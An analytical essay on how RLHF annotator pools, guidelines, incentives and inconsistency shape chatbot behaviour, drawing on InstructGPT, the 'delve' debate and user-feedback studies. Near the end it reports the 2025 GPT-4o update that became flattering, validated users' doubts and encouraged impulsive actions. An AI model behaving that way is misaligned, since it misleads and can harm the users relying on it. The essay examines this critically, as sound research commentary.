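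Even within the InstructGPT project, a second group of contractors, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed with one another nearly five percentage points more often than the people who produced the training data. That is nearly half the gap between the two companies. The difference might be due to the people or to the answers they compared. The second group supplied no training labels, so if they worked only on the final evaluation, they may also have followed a different rule.

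### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A developer could adapt the hate speech experiment to chatbot answers by randomly assigning annotators from one pool to three groups with different guidelines. One group would choose the answer they personally preferred, the second would put helpfulness first, and the third would put truthfulness first. Everyone would get the same prompts, answers, layout and pay. The prompts should be a random sample of real requests, because a set full of conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness would exaggerate the effect.

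The developer would also have to allow for disagreement among people given the same instructions. Suppose 70% of the helpfulness group and 40% of the truthfulness group choose answer A. Two people from different groups would then disagree 54% of the time. Two people from the same group would disagree 42% of the time in the helpfulness group and 48% in the truthfulness group, which averages 45%. Only the extra nine percentage points reflect the difference in instructions. In general, if shares p and q of the two groups choose A, disagreement between the groups exceeds the average disagreement within them by (p − q)².

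To find out whether the instructions also change the chatbot, the developer would train a separate reward model and chatbot on each group's labels. Two of the groups should get identical instructions, because any difference between their chatbots would come from the choice of people or from chance.

Annotators could also note which rule decided each choice. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that they usually don't, so the link between a guideline and a label is lost. With these notes, OpenAI could have checked how often InstructGPT's annotators chose a hedged answer because of the instruction to reward humility.

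## How far does a model depend on the few people who labelled for it?

Two annotators with the same instructions can still give different labels, so a chatbot that learned from 40 contractors might suit those 40 and few other people. OpenAI tested for this in the InstructGPT project and got reassuring results, but every labeller in its tests came from the same two vendors. Small pools are also a statistical concern when the labels depend on taste or values.

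### Did InstructGPT please people who hadn't trained it?

OpenAI hired a second group of contractors who supplied no training labels. Ouyang and colleagues report that this group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original contractors did. The model therefore hadn't just learned the quirks of its labellers.

The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups. They trained reward models on the labels of four groups, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over chance was seven-eighths as large for the left-out group.

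These tests show that a model can generalise from some of OpenAI's contractors to others. The second group did not take the screening test, but its members also came from Upwork and Scale AI. Everyone in the five-group test had passed the screening, and if the groups were of equal size, each reward model was trained on labels from about 32 similar people.

GPT-3 was also easy to beat because it often didn't do what the user asked. A harder test would use pairs of competent answers that differ in something people disagree about, such as how blunt to be.

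The small drop in accuracy could also come from a large disagreement on a few comparisons. Suppose the left-out group had exactly the opposite preferences on one comparison in 16 and the usual ones on the rest. The reward model's accuracy would fall from 72.4% to 27.6% on those comparisons, and its overall accuracy would be 69.6%, the figure OpenAI found. A slight difference on every comparison would give the same average. Ouyang and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users, and prompts that divide people, need more study.

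### How 100,000 labels can be worth 400

Suppose a developer wants to know how often the public prefers the longer of two good answers, and collects 5,000 labels from each of 20 people. If each of those 100,000 labels came from a different, randomly chosen person, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. But someone who likes long answers will probably keep choosing them, so the developer learns little about other people's preferences by collecting more labels from her.

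Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per person, and ρ is the share of the variation in labels that comes from stable differences between people. If everyone has the same tendency, ρ is 0. If each person always makes the same choice but people differ, ρ is 1. Dividing the total number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of labels from different people that would be equally informative.

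If ρ is 0.05, an illustrative value, and people choose the longer answer half the time on average, then most individuals choose it between about 39% and 61% of the time. Even these modest differences give a design effect of 1 + 4,999 × 0.05, or about 251. The 100,000 labels therefore give as much precision as about 400 independent labels, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Collecting more labels from the same people hardly helps. Another 100,000 would raise the effective sample by less than one, because it can never exceed the number of people divided by ρ, which is 20/0.05, or 400. Recruiting more people helps a great deal, even if the total number of labels stays at 100,000:

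| People | Labels from each | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 40 | 2,500 | 790 | ±3.5 points |
| 200 | 500 | 3,900 | ±1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 17,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | 69,000 | ±0.4 points |

If some people label much more than others, the limit is the effective number of annotators divided by ρ. At one stage of Anthropic's 2022 project, the effective number was at most about 31. With the same illustrative ρ, labels from that pool could not have been worth more than about 620 independent labels, however many were collected.

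Labels from a single ranking also overlap. A contractor who ranked nine answers for InstructGPT produced 36 pairs, but if she put A above B and B above C, her preference for A over C added no information. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning details of the training data that didn't carry over to new comparisons. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together, so that they no longer counted as 36 separate pieces of evidence. The change didn't make the contractor's preferences more typical of the public's.

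### When does a small pool matter?

A small pool of annotators is enough to catch plain errors. If one answer gives the wrong date for the moon landing, any annotator who checks will prefer the other, and adding a thousand more people wouldn't change the label. But a small pool can miss an error that nobody in it recognises. If none of 20 annotators knows Bengali, they could all approve a bad translation into it.

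Small pools of annotators are riskier when people consistently differ in taste or values, such as how long they think an answer should be, how much sympathy it should show, or whether it should comment on the user's morals. If the 20 annotators like warm answers more than the public does, that preference can affect thousands of labels on unrelated prompts.

The standard theory of preference labels ignores this dependence on a few people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that it treats each label as a random draw from the whole population. They propose a more realistic model in which an annotator sometimes judges carefully and sometimes picks at random. If 80% of people prefer answer A but a fifth of the labels are random, A gets 74% of the labels. Random picks weaken the majority's preference but don't reverse it, whereas the tastes of an unusual pool of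 annotators can reverse it.

The design effect gives a rough estimate of how many annotators a developer needs. For a margin of error of three points, the developer needs an effective sample of about 1,070, and therefore at least 1,070 × ρ people. That is 11 people if ρ is 0.01, 54 if it is 0.05 and 535 if it is 0.5. Developers that record who supplied each label could estimate ρ for qualities such as length and recruit accordingly. Liu and colleagues study a different question, how many of an annotator's labels a company should inspect to judge her work.

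These numbers are calculated as if the annotators were a random sample of the public. Ten thousand people from one vendor would give a very precise estimate of what that vendor's workers prefer, but the estimate could still be wrong about what everyone else prefers.

### How training can silence a minority

Even a perfectly representative pool of labellers doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will reflect a minority's preferences. Suppose 80% of labels favour answer A and 20% favour answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. This gap accurately records the split, so the reward model still reflects the minority's preference at this stage.

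What happens to the minority in the last stage of training depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the version of the objective without InstructGPT's extra term for ordinary text prediction, the best possible chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/β).

If A and B start out equally likely, the trained chatbot gives A rather than B at odds of 4^(1/β) to one. The table gives the odds for different splits and penalty weights.

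| Labels for A | Score gap | Odds of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

Suppose one label in five favoured answer B, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer. At β = 1, the ideal chatbot gives B one time in five, matching the labels. At β = 0.1, it gives B about once in a million times. Real training stops short of this ideal, and the two answers rarely start out equally likely, so the actual odds will probably differ. But whenever β is below 1, the ideal chatbot exaggerates the majority's lead.

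That is useful if A is correct and B is wrong, since users don't want the wrong answer a fifth of the time. It's harder to defend if B is the style that a fifth of users prefer.

In a small pool, the public's minority preference may also become the majority preference by chance. Suppose 55% of the public always prefers A, 45% always prefers B, and a developer recruits 20 people at random. The chance that most of them prefer B is about 25%. If they split 11 to 9 for B and β is 0.1, training turns that majority into odds of more than seven to one for B. With 1,000 people, the chance of a majority for B would be less than one in a thousand.

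### Can a model learn who its annotators are?

Before chatbots became popular, researchers knew that models could pick up the habits of individual annotators. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets for testing language understanding, in which a few crowdworkers had written a large share of the examples. Models did better when given the identity of each example's writer, and they could identify the most prolific writers from the text. They often did worse on examples by people who hadn't contributed to the training data.

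Geva and colleagues recommended testing models on examples from people who had supplied no training data, as OpenAI later did. Their results probably overstate the risk for preference labels, because picking between two answers records less of an annotator's habits than writing a question in her own words. It takes many choices to reveal an annotator's taste, although the busiest annotators do make thousands.

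### Did Nigerian annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim that annotators influence a model's language is about the word "delve". In 2024, the Guardian journalist Alex Hern noted that ChatGPT used it far more than the rest of the internet did. He suggested that the word was common in Nigerian business English and that workers in Africa had passed it on to the model. For this to be true, Nigerians would have to use the word unusually often, and the workers' contribution would have to have caused ChatGPT's overuse.

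The evidence on Nigerian usage is mixed. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", that ChatGPT overused and that had recently spread in scientific abstracts. They compared collections of text from different varieties of English and found no variety in which these words were especially common, but most of the collections had only about a million words.

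Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked how often "delve into" appears in a widely used collection of online news. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English, and neither Nigerian nor Ghanaian English ranked near the top. But news isn't business English, and the collection includes articles published after ChatGPT's release, some of which ChatGPT may have partly written.

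Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found, by contrast, that "delve" was about four times as common in a collection of Nigerian writing as in an American one. But the Nigerian figure is based on only five pairs of neighbouring words containing "delve". Each use of a word normally appears in two such pairs, so the Nigerian texts may have used "delve" as few as three times.

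#### Do annotators prefer these words?

In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer texts that contain the overused words. They asked 201 people in India to compare pairs of scientific abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none. Overall, participants had no significant preference. When an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, they tended to choose the other one, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

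Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger experiment. They compared a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that had only learned to predict text with one that had also gone through later training, including training on preference labels. The version with later training used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, and the other used it 0.6 times. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, with one abstract in each pair containing many of the words that had become more common. They left out "delve" and other notorious examples. They recruited 400 participants, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, but excluded 46.8% of them, mostly for failing attention checks.

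The remaining participants chose the text with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report that this differs significantly from 50%, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person supplied about 19 of them and they all concern the same 30 pairs. They also ran an analysis that accounts for the repeated people and pairs, but its published test compares the result with zero instead of 50%. The figures from that analysis imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above 50%. The preference may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

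The experiment also had no comparison group from the US or Britain. As Juzek and Ward acknowledge, it can't separate the effect of dialect from those of age, location or the task. Tired annotators anywhere might take a word like "nuanced" as a sign of good writing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) overstates the earlier study's findings when it reports preference training as the most likely cause, since Juzek and Ward called their evidence mixed. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, more cautiously calls preference training a plausible contributor.

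#### Two newer tests

Scale AI's Remotasks platform cut off its Nigerian workers in March 2024, between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi used this as a natural experiment. If Nigerian annotators had influenced Llama 2, later training should have moved Llama 2's English closer to theirs, but should not have done the same for Llama 3.1. Chooi compared how often pairs of neighbouring words appeared in the models' answers and in Nigerian and American texts. On the measure below, 0 means identical usage and 1 means no pairs in common.

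| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before later training | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2 after later training | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1 before later training | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1 after later training | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Llama 2 moved away from both American English (by 0.0066) and Nigerian English (by 0.0033), although Chooi concludes that it moved towards Nigerian English. Llama 3.1 moved slightly further from Nigerian English than from American. Llama 2 used fewer contractions after training, which Chooi links to the formal English that Nigerians learn at school.

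We'd expect this pattern if annotators had influenced Llama 2's style, but there are other explanations. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale's Nigerian workers but has no direct evidence. The two models also differed in size and in other parts of their training, and the Nigerian and American texts may have covered different subjects. "Delve" doesn't fit the theory, because it appeared in more word pairs from the trained Llama 3.1 (12) than from the trained Llama 2 (seven). Chooi rightly considers these numbers too small to support a conclusion.

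*The One-Word Census* (2026) suggests looking at a stage before preference training, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The researchers tested models whose developers had released versions from each stage. At each stage, they asked one of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, about 200 times to pick a word. It never chose "serendipity" before learning from sample answers, but chose it 14% of the time afterwards. Preference training cut this to 7%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

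This shows that a model can acquire a favourite word before it is trained on any preference labels. It doesn't show where "delve" came from, because picking a random word is very different from writing an essay. Annotators might still be responsible for the habit if they wrote the sample answers, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. In that case, replacing only the people who compare answers wouldn't remove its source.

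Hern's theory therefore remains unproven, but people who write formal English can still suffer when "delve" makes readers suspect that AI wrote their text. In 2024, the investor Paul Graham posted that an email pitching a project contained the word, which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Ugwuanyi quotes Nigerians who replied that they had learned such words at school and that foreign students were already suspected of cheating.

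## Can paid annotators stand in for users who have a stake in the answer?

A developer that trains a chatbot on annotators' labels assumes that annotators can tell which of two answers better serves the person who asked, even though they didn't ask the question themselves, won't act on the answer and are paid by the task or hour.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that because "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts", a labeler who has only the text may misunderstand what the user intended. They told labelers to infer the intention as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. These instructions deal with obviously confusing prompts, but not with prompts that seem clear and leave out something important.

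Random mistakes only add noise to the labels, but systematic mistakes are worse because the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

### A question about a blocked nose

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which medicine from the pharmacy will clear her blocked nose fastest. She has high blood pressure, but doesn't mention it because she sees no connection. Answer A is friendly and well organised. It recommends the decongestant pseudoephedrine and explains when to take it. Answer B asks whether she has high blood pressure or takes other medicines, because some decongestants can raise blood pressure, and suggests a saline spray in the meantime.

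B is better for her, but an annotator could easily choose A. He doesn't know about her blood pressure, and he has little incentive to spend a few minutes looking up who should avoid pseudoephedrine, because nothing happens to him if he doesn't. He may also never have thought about how careful a chatbot should be with cold remedies, in which case he has no settled opinion and might choose A today and B next week. More information would help with the missing context, and better pay or checks might make him more careful, but these wouldn't necessarily give him a stable preference.

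A high agreement rate can hide this kind of mistake. Suppose 100 people send the same question and ten of them have high blood pressure. An annotator who always chooses A picks the more convenient answer for 90 of them. But B takes those 90 only a few extra seconds, while A could harm the other ten. Since the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart either, it should probably give everyone B.

### How well do outsiders judge someone else's conversation?

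Several studies have compared users' judgements with outsiders' judgements of the same conversations. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations with four chatbots designed to show empathy. Users rated their own conversations straight afterwards. The researchers then paid MTurk workers, three per task, to read the conversations and answer the same questions.

Readers' ratings of individual conversations correlated only weakly with users' ratings (0.32). GPT-4, given detailed instructions, produced ratings that correlated more strongly with users' (0.58). The readers also barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.05 and 0.11). Users rated conversations about happy and sad things differently, but the readers' ratings didn't clearly show this difference.

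When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each chatbot, the correlation between users and readers rose to 0.97. That figure rests on very few data points, and the correlation between the two groups' rankings was only 0.61. Still, readers seem much better at judging which chatbot people like than at judging whether a particular conversation went well. A reward model learns from individual labels but combines thousands of them, so some of the readers' mistakes can cancel out.

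This experiment is an imperfect test of whether paid annotators can stand in for users. The "users" were also paid, and they acted out emotional situations the researchers had assigned, so they had no real stake in the replies. The chatbots were much weaker than current ones. The researchers rejected a quarter of the readers' assignments for suspicious speed or contradictory answers, so some of the remaining readers may have been careless too.

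Older research on a voice assistant suggests that outsiders judge single responses better than whole conversations. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), eight people used Amazon's Alexa to complete set tasks. Annotators' ratings of single responses correlated at 0.76 with the users' own, but the correlation fell to 0.36 when both groups rated how the whole exchange had gone so far. An outsider can usually tell whether Alexa played the right song, but has more trouble telling how annoyed the user is after asking three times.

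*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) also found that annotators matched users better on single turns than on whole conversations. The researchers examined 33 conversations where the two groups' ratings differed by at least two points. Users had minded answers that were too long or too short, and annotators had missed rude or outdated replies. After annotators consulted and revised their ratings, their scores were closer to users', but they were little better at ranking conversations as users did, which is closer to what a reward model needs.

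Outsiders also have trouble judging other people's emotions and personal tastes. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), readers labelled the emotions in other people's posts, and their agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that people often failed to predict someone's preferences even when given a description of that person. Project Lily's reviewers receive summaries of users' ChatGPT memories. These may therefore help less than OpenAI hopes, although knowing about a medical condition is more useful than knowing someone's hobbies.

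#### Users don't always agree with themselves

Nobody should expect annotators to match users perfectly, because users change their minds. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they made the same choice again only 68% of the time. Suppose a user picks the same answer in any given pair with probability p. Two independent choices match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Suppose a user judges the same pairs of answers twice and repeats 68% of her choices. We would expect this if she independently picked the answer she usually prefers 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A perfect stand-in, who always picked the answer she usually prefers, would match 80% of her choices. If her consistency varies between pairs but she still repeats 68% of her choices overall, the stand-in's maximum is lower, but never below 68%. This ceiling is a rough estimate, but an annotator who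 matches users 70% of the time could be doing very well.

The researchers dealt with the problem by testing their models only on pairs where the user had called one answer much better. That makes the test more reliable but leaves out the slight preferences that may shape much of a chatbot's style.

### What do annotators gain from being careful?

The woman with the blocked nose bears the consequences of a bad answer, while the annotator usually earns the same whether he judges it well or badly. Much of what outsiders know about how contractors on OpenAI's projects respond to being paid this way comes from two investigations that Cox published in September 2026.

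In Project Lily, contractors rate answers to real ChatGPT prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. They judge whether an answer addresses the question, whether it is flattering or patronising, and whether it overuses emojis and "AI-speak". They flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. A reviewer could therefore do the job properly and still give a high rating to an answer recommending pseudoephedrine to someone who can't safely take it. OpenAI may have other teams that check medical facts, but Lily's ratings still wouldn't measure whether an answer is safe to follow.

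One reviewer told Cox that the work paid more than $50 an hour but was mostly repetitive, and that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. At that rate, low pay can't be the whole problem. If two rules conflict, the reviewer's safest option may be to guess which one the person checking his work prefers, and that guess may not take the user's needs into account.

For the other investigation, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said people had lost their places for using AI to do the work. One said colleagues used it "all the time". Another admitted using it because they "needed a little boost", and showed Cox what they described as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

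According to an internal document, AI detectors are unreliable and the people who check contractors' work should not use them. They look instead for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The vendor Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it bans the use of language models in its contracts and immediately removes anyone it catches. These checks probably catch the clumsiest cases most easily, since a contractor who asks a model which answer is better, waits ten minutes and clicks the button leaves much less evidence than one who pastes in a written critique.

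A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. They told Cox it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", as International Business Times also reports.

These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. They do show that some contractors get past the checks for a while, and that even when a vendor promises human judgement, a human may not have judged every answer.

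One saboteur would have little effect on a large pool. If careful annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time and a saboteur who reverses their choices supplies 1% of the labels, the better answer still gets 79.4% of the labels. Shortcuts that many people take are a bigger concern. Annotators in a hurry probably pick the answer that looks better at a glance rather than picking at random. It may look better because it is longer, neater or more confident, and the reward model would learn to score those qualities highly.

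#### Can better checks and pay fix this?

Liu and colleagues study how a company should monitor and pay annotators. The standard check compares some of an annotator's labels with an expert's. Like OpenAI's screening test, it can't distinguish unusual taste from carelessness. They propose checking whether annotators agree with themselves.

Suppose an annotator sees the same pair of responses twice. If she is careful both times, she gives the same answer 90% of the time, and whenever she isn't careful, she picks at random. If she is careful with 80% of her labels, independently each time, she is careful both times in 64% of cases, and her answers match about 76% of the time overall. If she is careful with only half her labels, they match 60% of the time. A company that knew the 90% figure could estimate how careful she is from how often her answers match.

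This check avoids penalising people for unusual tastes, but an honest annotator with no firm opinion on cold remedies might fail it. A saboteur who reliably picks the worse answer would pass, and so would someone who never notices that a medicine is dangerous. A company that used both checks would catch more of these problems, since a pharmacist comparing labels would object to those from the last two annotators.

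Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of paying for quality. One is a bonus for passing a threshold, and the other is pay that rises steadily with the measured quality of the work. They calculate how much worse off the company is than it would be if it could observe quality directly. With n checked labels, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to

1/√(n log n) for the bonus, and 1/n for steadily rising pay.

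Increasing the number of checked labels from 100 to 400 would therefore cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size under the bonus scheme and 25% under the other scheme. This is a reason to avoid all-or-nothing bonuses, at least if the model is realistic. The model assumes that annotators can choose any level of care, whereas earlier theory, which favoured the bonus, let them choose between only a few levels.

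Both schemes reward whatever the company measures. If the company checks whether an annotator agrees with an expert, she has a reason to agree, but this helps the user only if the expert knows what the user needs.

### Does the annotator have a preference at all?

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their earlier and later answers on several issues had little relation to each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that annotators often do the same, especially on questions about values.

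The researchers used two datasets, PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers in their own conversations, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. They looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. A program measured how similar the texts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

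| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's rate of inconsistency | 56% | 37% |

The 20% and 56% figures for PRISM are hard to reconcile. Either people with only a few similar pairs were much less consistent than the rest, or the median leaves out some of the consistent people. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the typical annotator is often inconsistent, but PRISM's participants look considerably more reliable by the 20% figure than by the 56% figure.

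In 44 of PRISM's inconsistent cases, a person scored an identical answer to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers attributed 25 of these cases to the person having no real preference. One person said "Hello" to a chatbot on three occasions and scored its identical greeting 10, 50 and 100.

Some of these scores may have a more charitable explanation. PRISM's participants saw several answers side by side at the start of each conversation, so an ordinary greeting might have scored 100 next to a bad one and 10 next to a better one. We also can't estimate from the 44 cases how many annotators lack preferences, because the researchers selected those cases for their inconsistency.

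Ghafouri and colleagues attributed another 14 cases to preferences that people form on the spot. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 on two occasions to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Both scores are understandable, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive. The researchers accept that such a preference can be worth recording if the person leans the same way most of the time.

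PluriHarms examined seven pairs of prompts in more detail, including three that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of ratings on those three pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

#### The 18.6% and the 13 points

Ghafouri and colleagues then found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful by an average of 13.19 points, whereas random inconsistency would push ratings in both directions.

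The paper's abstract describes those 13 points as the amount by which filtering shifts the average, but the main text gives them as the gap between the two halves. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the inconsistent half would raise the average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

Inconsistency may not account for all of the 18.6%, because removing a similar number of annotators at random would also change some close verdicts. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, so people who see harm everywhere will tend to look consistent. This could explain part of the 13-point gap. Consistent annotators are not necessarily right about harm.

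Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would produce a better reward model, or how common the problem is in other datasets, most of which don't record repeated judgements. They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. Both datasets consist of scores, and someone whose scores vary may still favour the same answer each time.

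Asking annotators the same question twice can't reveal whether they interpret it differently from one another. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both would answer consistently, but a developer who combined their labels would be mixing answers to two different questions.

PRISM's participants were scoring answers to their own messages, so this evidence casts doubt on users as well as annotators. Being the user doesn't guarantee that a person has a settled opinion, although someone who has to decide what to do about a real problem may think harder than someone saying hello to a chatbot in a study.

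### Users are not a clean standard either

A developer who doubts that annotators can stand in for users might prefer to train on users' own ratings. OpenAI made more use of such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

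In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes, including the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also noted that users' feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

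Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

In this case, a few outsiders noticed a problem that users' ratings had missed. But OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI's explanation was its own assessment after the fact. Users also gave their ratings before most of them could have found out whether the advice was any good. Someone may like an enthusiastic reply to a business plan and regret it only after quitting their job. Users' ratings might be much more useful if developers asked for them later, although fewer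 people would probably reply.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta used annotators to limit the influence of users' ratings. They trained one reward model on the "love" reactions people gave to Meta AI's answers, a second on expert annotators' preferences and a third to penalise harmful answers. They left users' attempts to provoke bad behaviour in the first model's data and relied on the third model to counteract any bias towards unsafe answers. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a love reaction.

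Other research, however, shows that reward models can learn a lot from users' behaviour. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on people's reactions in real conversations, without any preference pairs from annotators. These models had 4 or 8 billion parameters, but on standard tests they matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion. The paper suggests that users tend to react badly to long but wrong answers. The tests don't measure whether users were better off afterwards.

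Users can also be careless when labelling answers, even if they have a stake in them. When ChatGPT asks which of two answers is better, a user may click either one just to get on with her work. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently, and proposes using each user's choices to estimate how attentive they are.

#### What public voting sites can tell us

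On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compares some of these votes with experts' judgements of the same answers. Users and experts agreed 72–83% of the time. Two experts agreed 79.4% of the time when GPT-4 Turbo faced one model, and 89.8% when it faced another.

The researchers attribute the gap mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That is believable, but the people who asked the questions may sometimes have had reasons the experts couldn't see, and we can't tell from a disagreement alone which side missed something.

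*VisionArena* (2024) reports similar results for conversations that include images. In 100 comparisons, the experts, who were PhD students, agreed with users almost as often as they agreed with one another. The rates were 72% and 77% excluding ties, and 56% and 59% including them.

This gives some support to the assumption that annotators can stand in for users, but visitors to these sites may not have much at stake in the answer. Someone who asks two chatbots for a poem for fun is closer to an annotator than to a patient. The results are therefore better evidence of how outsiders compare with curious visitors than of how they compare with people who need help.

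Careless votes are also hard to remove. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found very low agreement on open-ended questions, even among well-intentioned annotators with clear guidelines, so a site can't tell whether an unusual vote on such a question reflects carelessness or taste. Someone who wants to manipulate the rankings can exploit this by asking only open-ended questions, where any vote looks plausible.

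### When does an outsider judge better than the user?

An expert annotator is useful when the user can't see what is wrong with an answer. People often ask a chatbot about medicine or law because they don't know the subject, so they are unlikely to notice a wrong dose or a missed deadline. An expert is also less likely to be swayed by flattery aimed at the user. But the user knows what she meant to ask, what she has already tried and how much detail she can take in.

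The best judge therefore depends on what the label is supposed to measure. The table gives some examples.

| Question about an answer | Who can probably judge it best |
|---|---|
| Did it deal with what the user meant? | The user |
| Were its length and tone right for her? | The user |
| Is the medicine safe for her? | A pharmacist who knows her medical history |
| Was the career advice any good? | The user, some months later |
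| Is her complaint about a neighbour fair? | Someone other than the user, who has heard both sides |

A paid annotator and a pharmacist are both outsiders, but an annotator who knows nothing about medicine has neither the user's context nor the pharmacist's knowledge, so his independence helps little when he judges the answers about a blocked nose. It helps more when one answer agrees with everything the user has written, since he has no reason to be flattered.

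A single preference label can't show that the user was right about the tone and the pharmacist about the drug. A developer could collect the two judgements separately and decide how to combine them, much as Meta's researchers did with love reactions, expert preferences and safety. For the woman with the blocked nose, the pharmacist's judgement of the decongestant should outweigh her thumbs-up, but she is the better judge of whether the warning was clear enough to act on.

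## Do the labels match what the public wants and needs?

Even if annotators judged every answer as the person asking would, their labels could be a poor guide to what other people want. Ouyang and colleagues raised this problem under the heading "Who are we aligning to?". InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its contractors, OpenAI's researchers and the customers who supplied the prompts, and none of these groups represents the public, or even all chatbot users. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, so early users came disproportionately from the company's networks.

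Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that RLHF can fit a model to a particular group of people for a particular use. They didn't claim to have chosen the right group, and they thought it impossible to train a model whose compromises everyone would endorse. How much the choice of group matters depends on how different other people's labels would be.

### Would other people have chosen a different chatbot?

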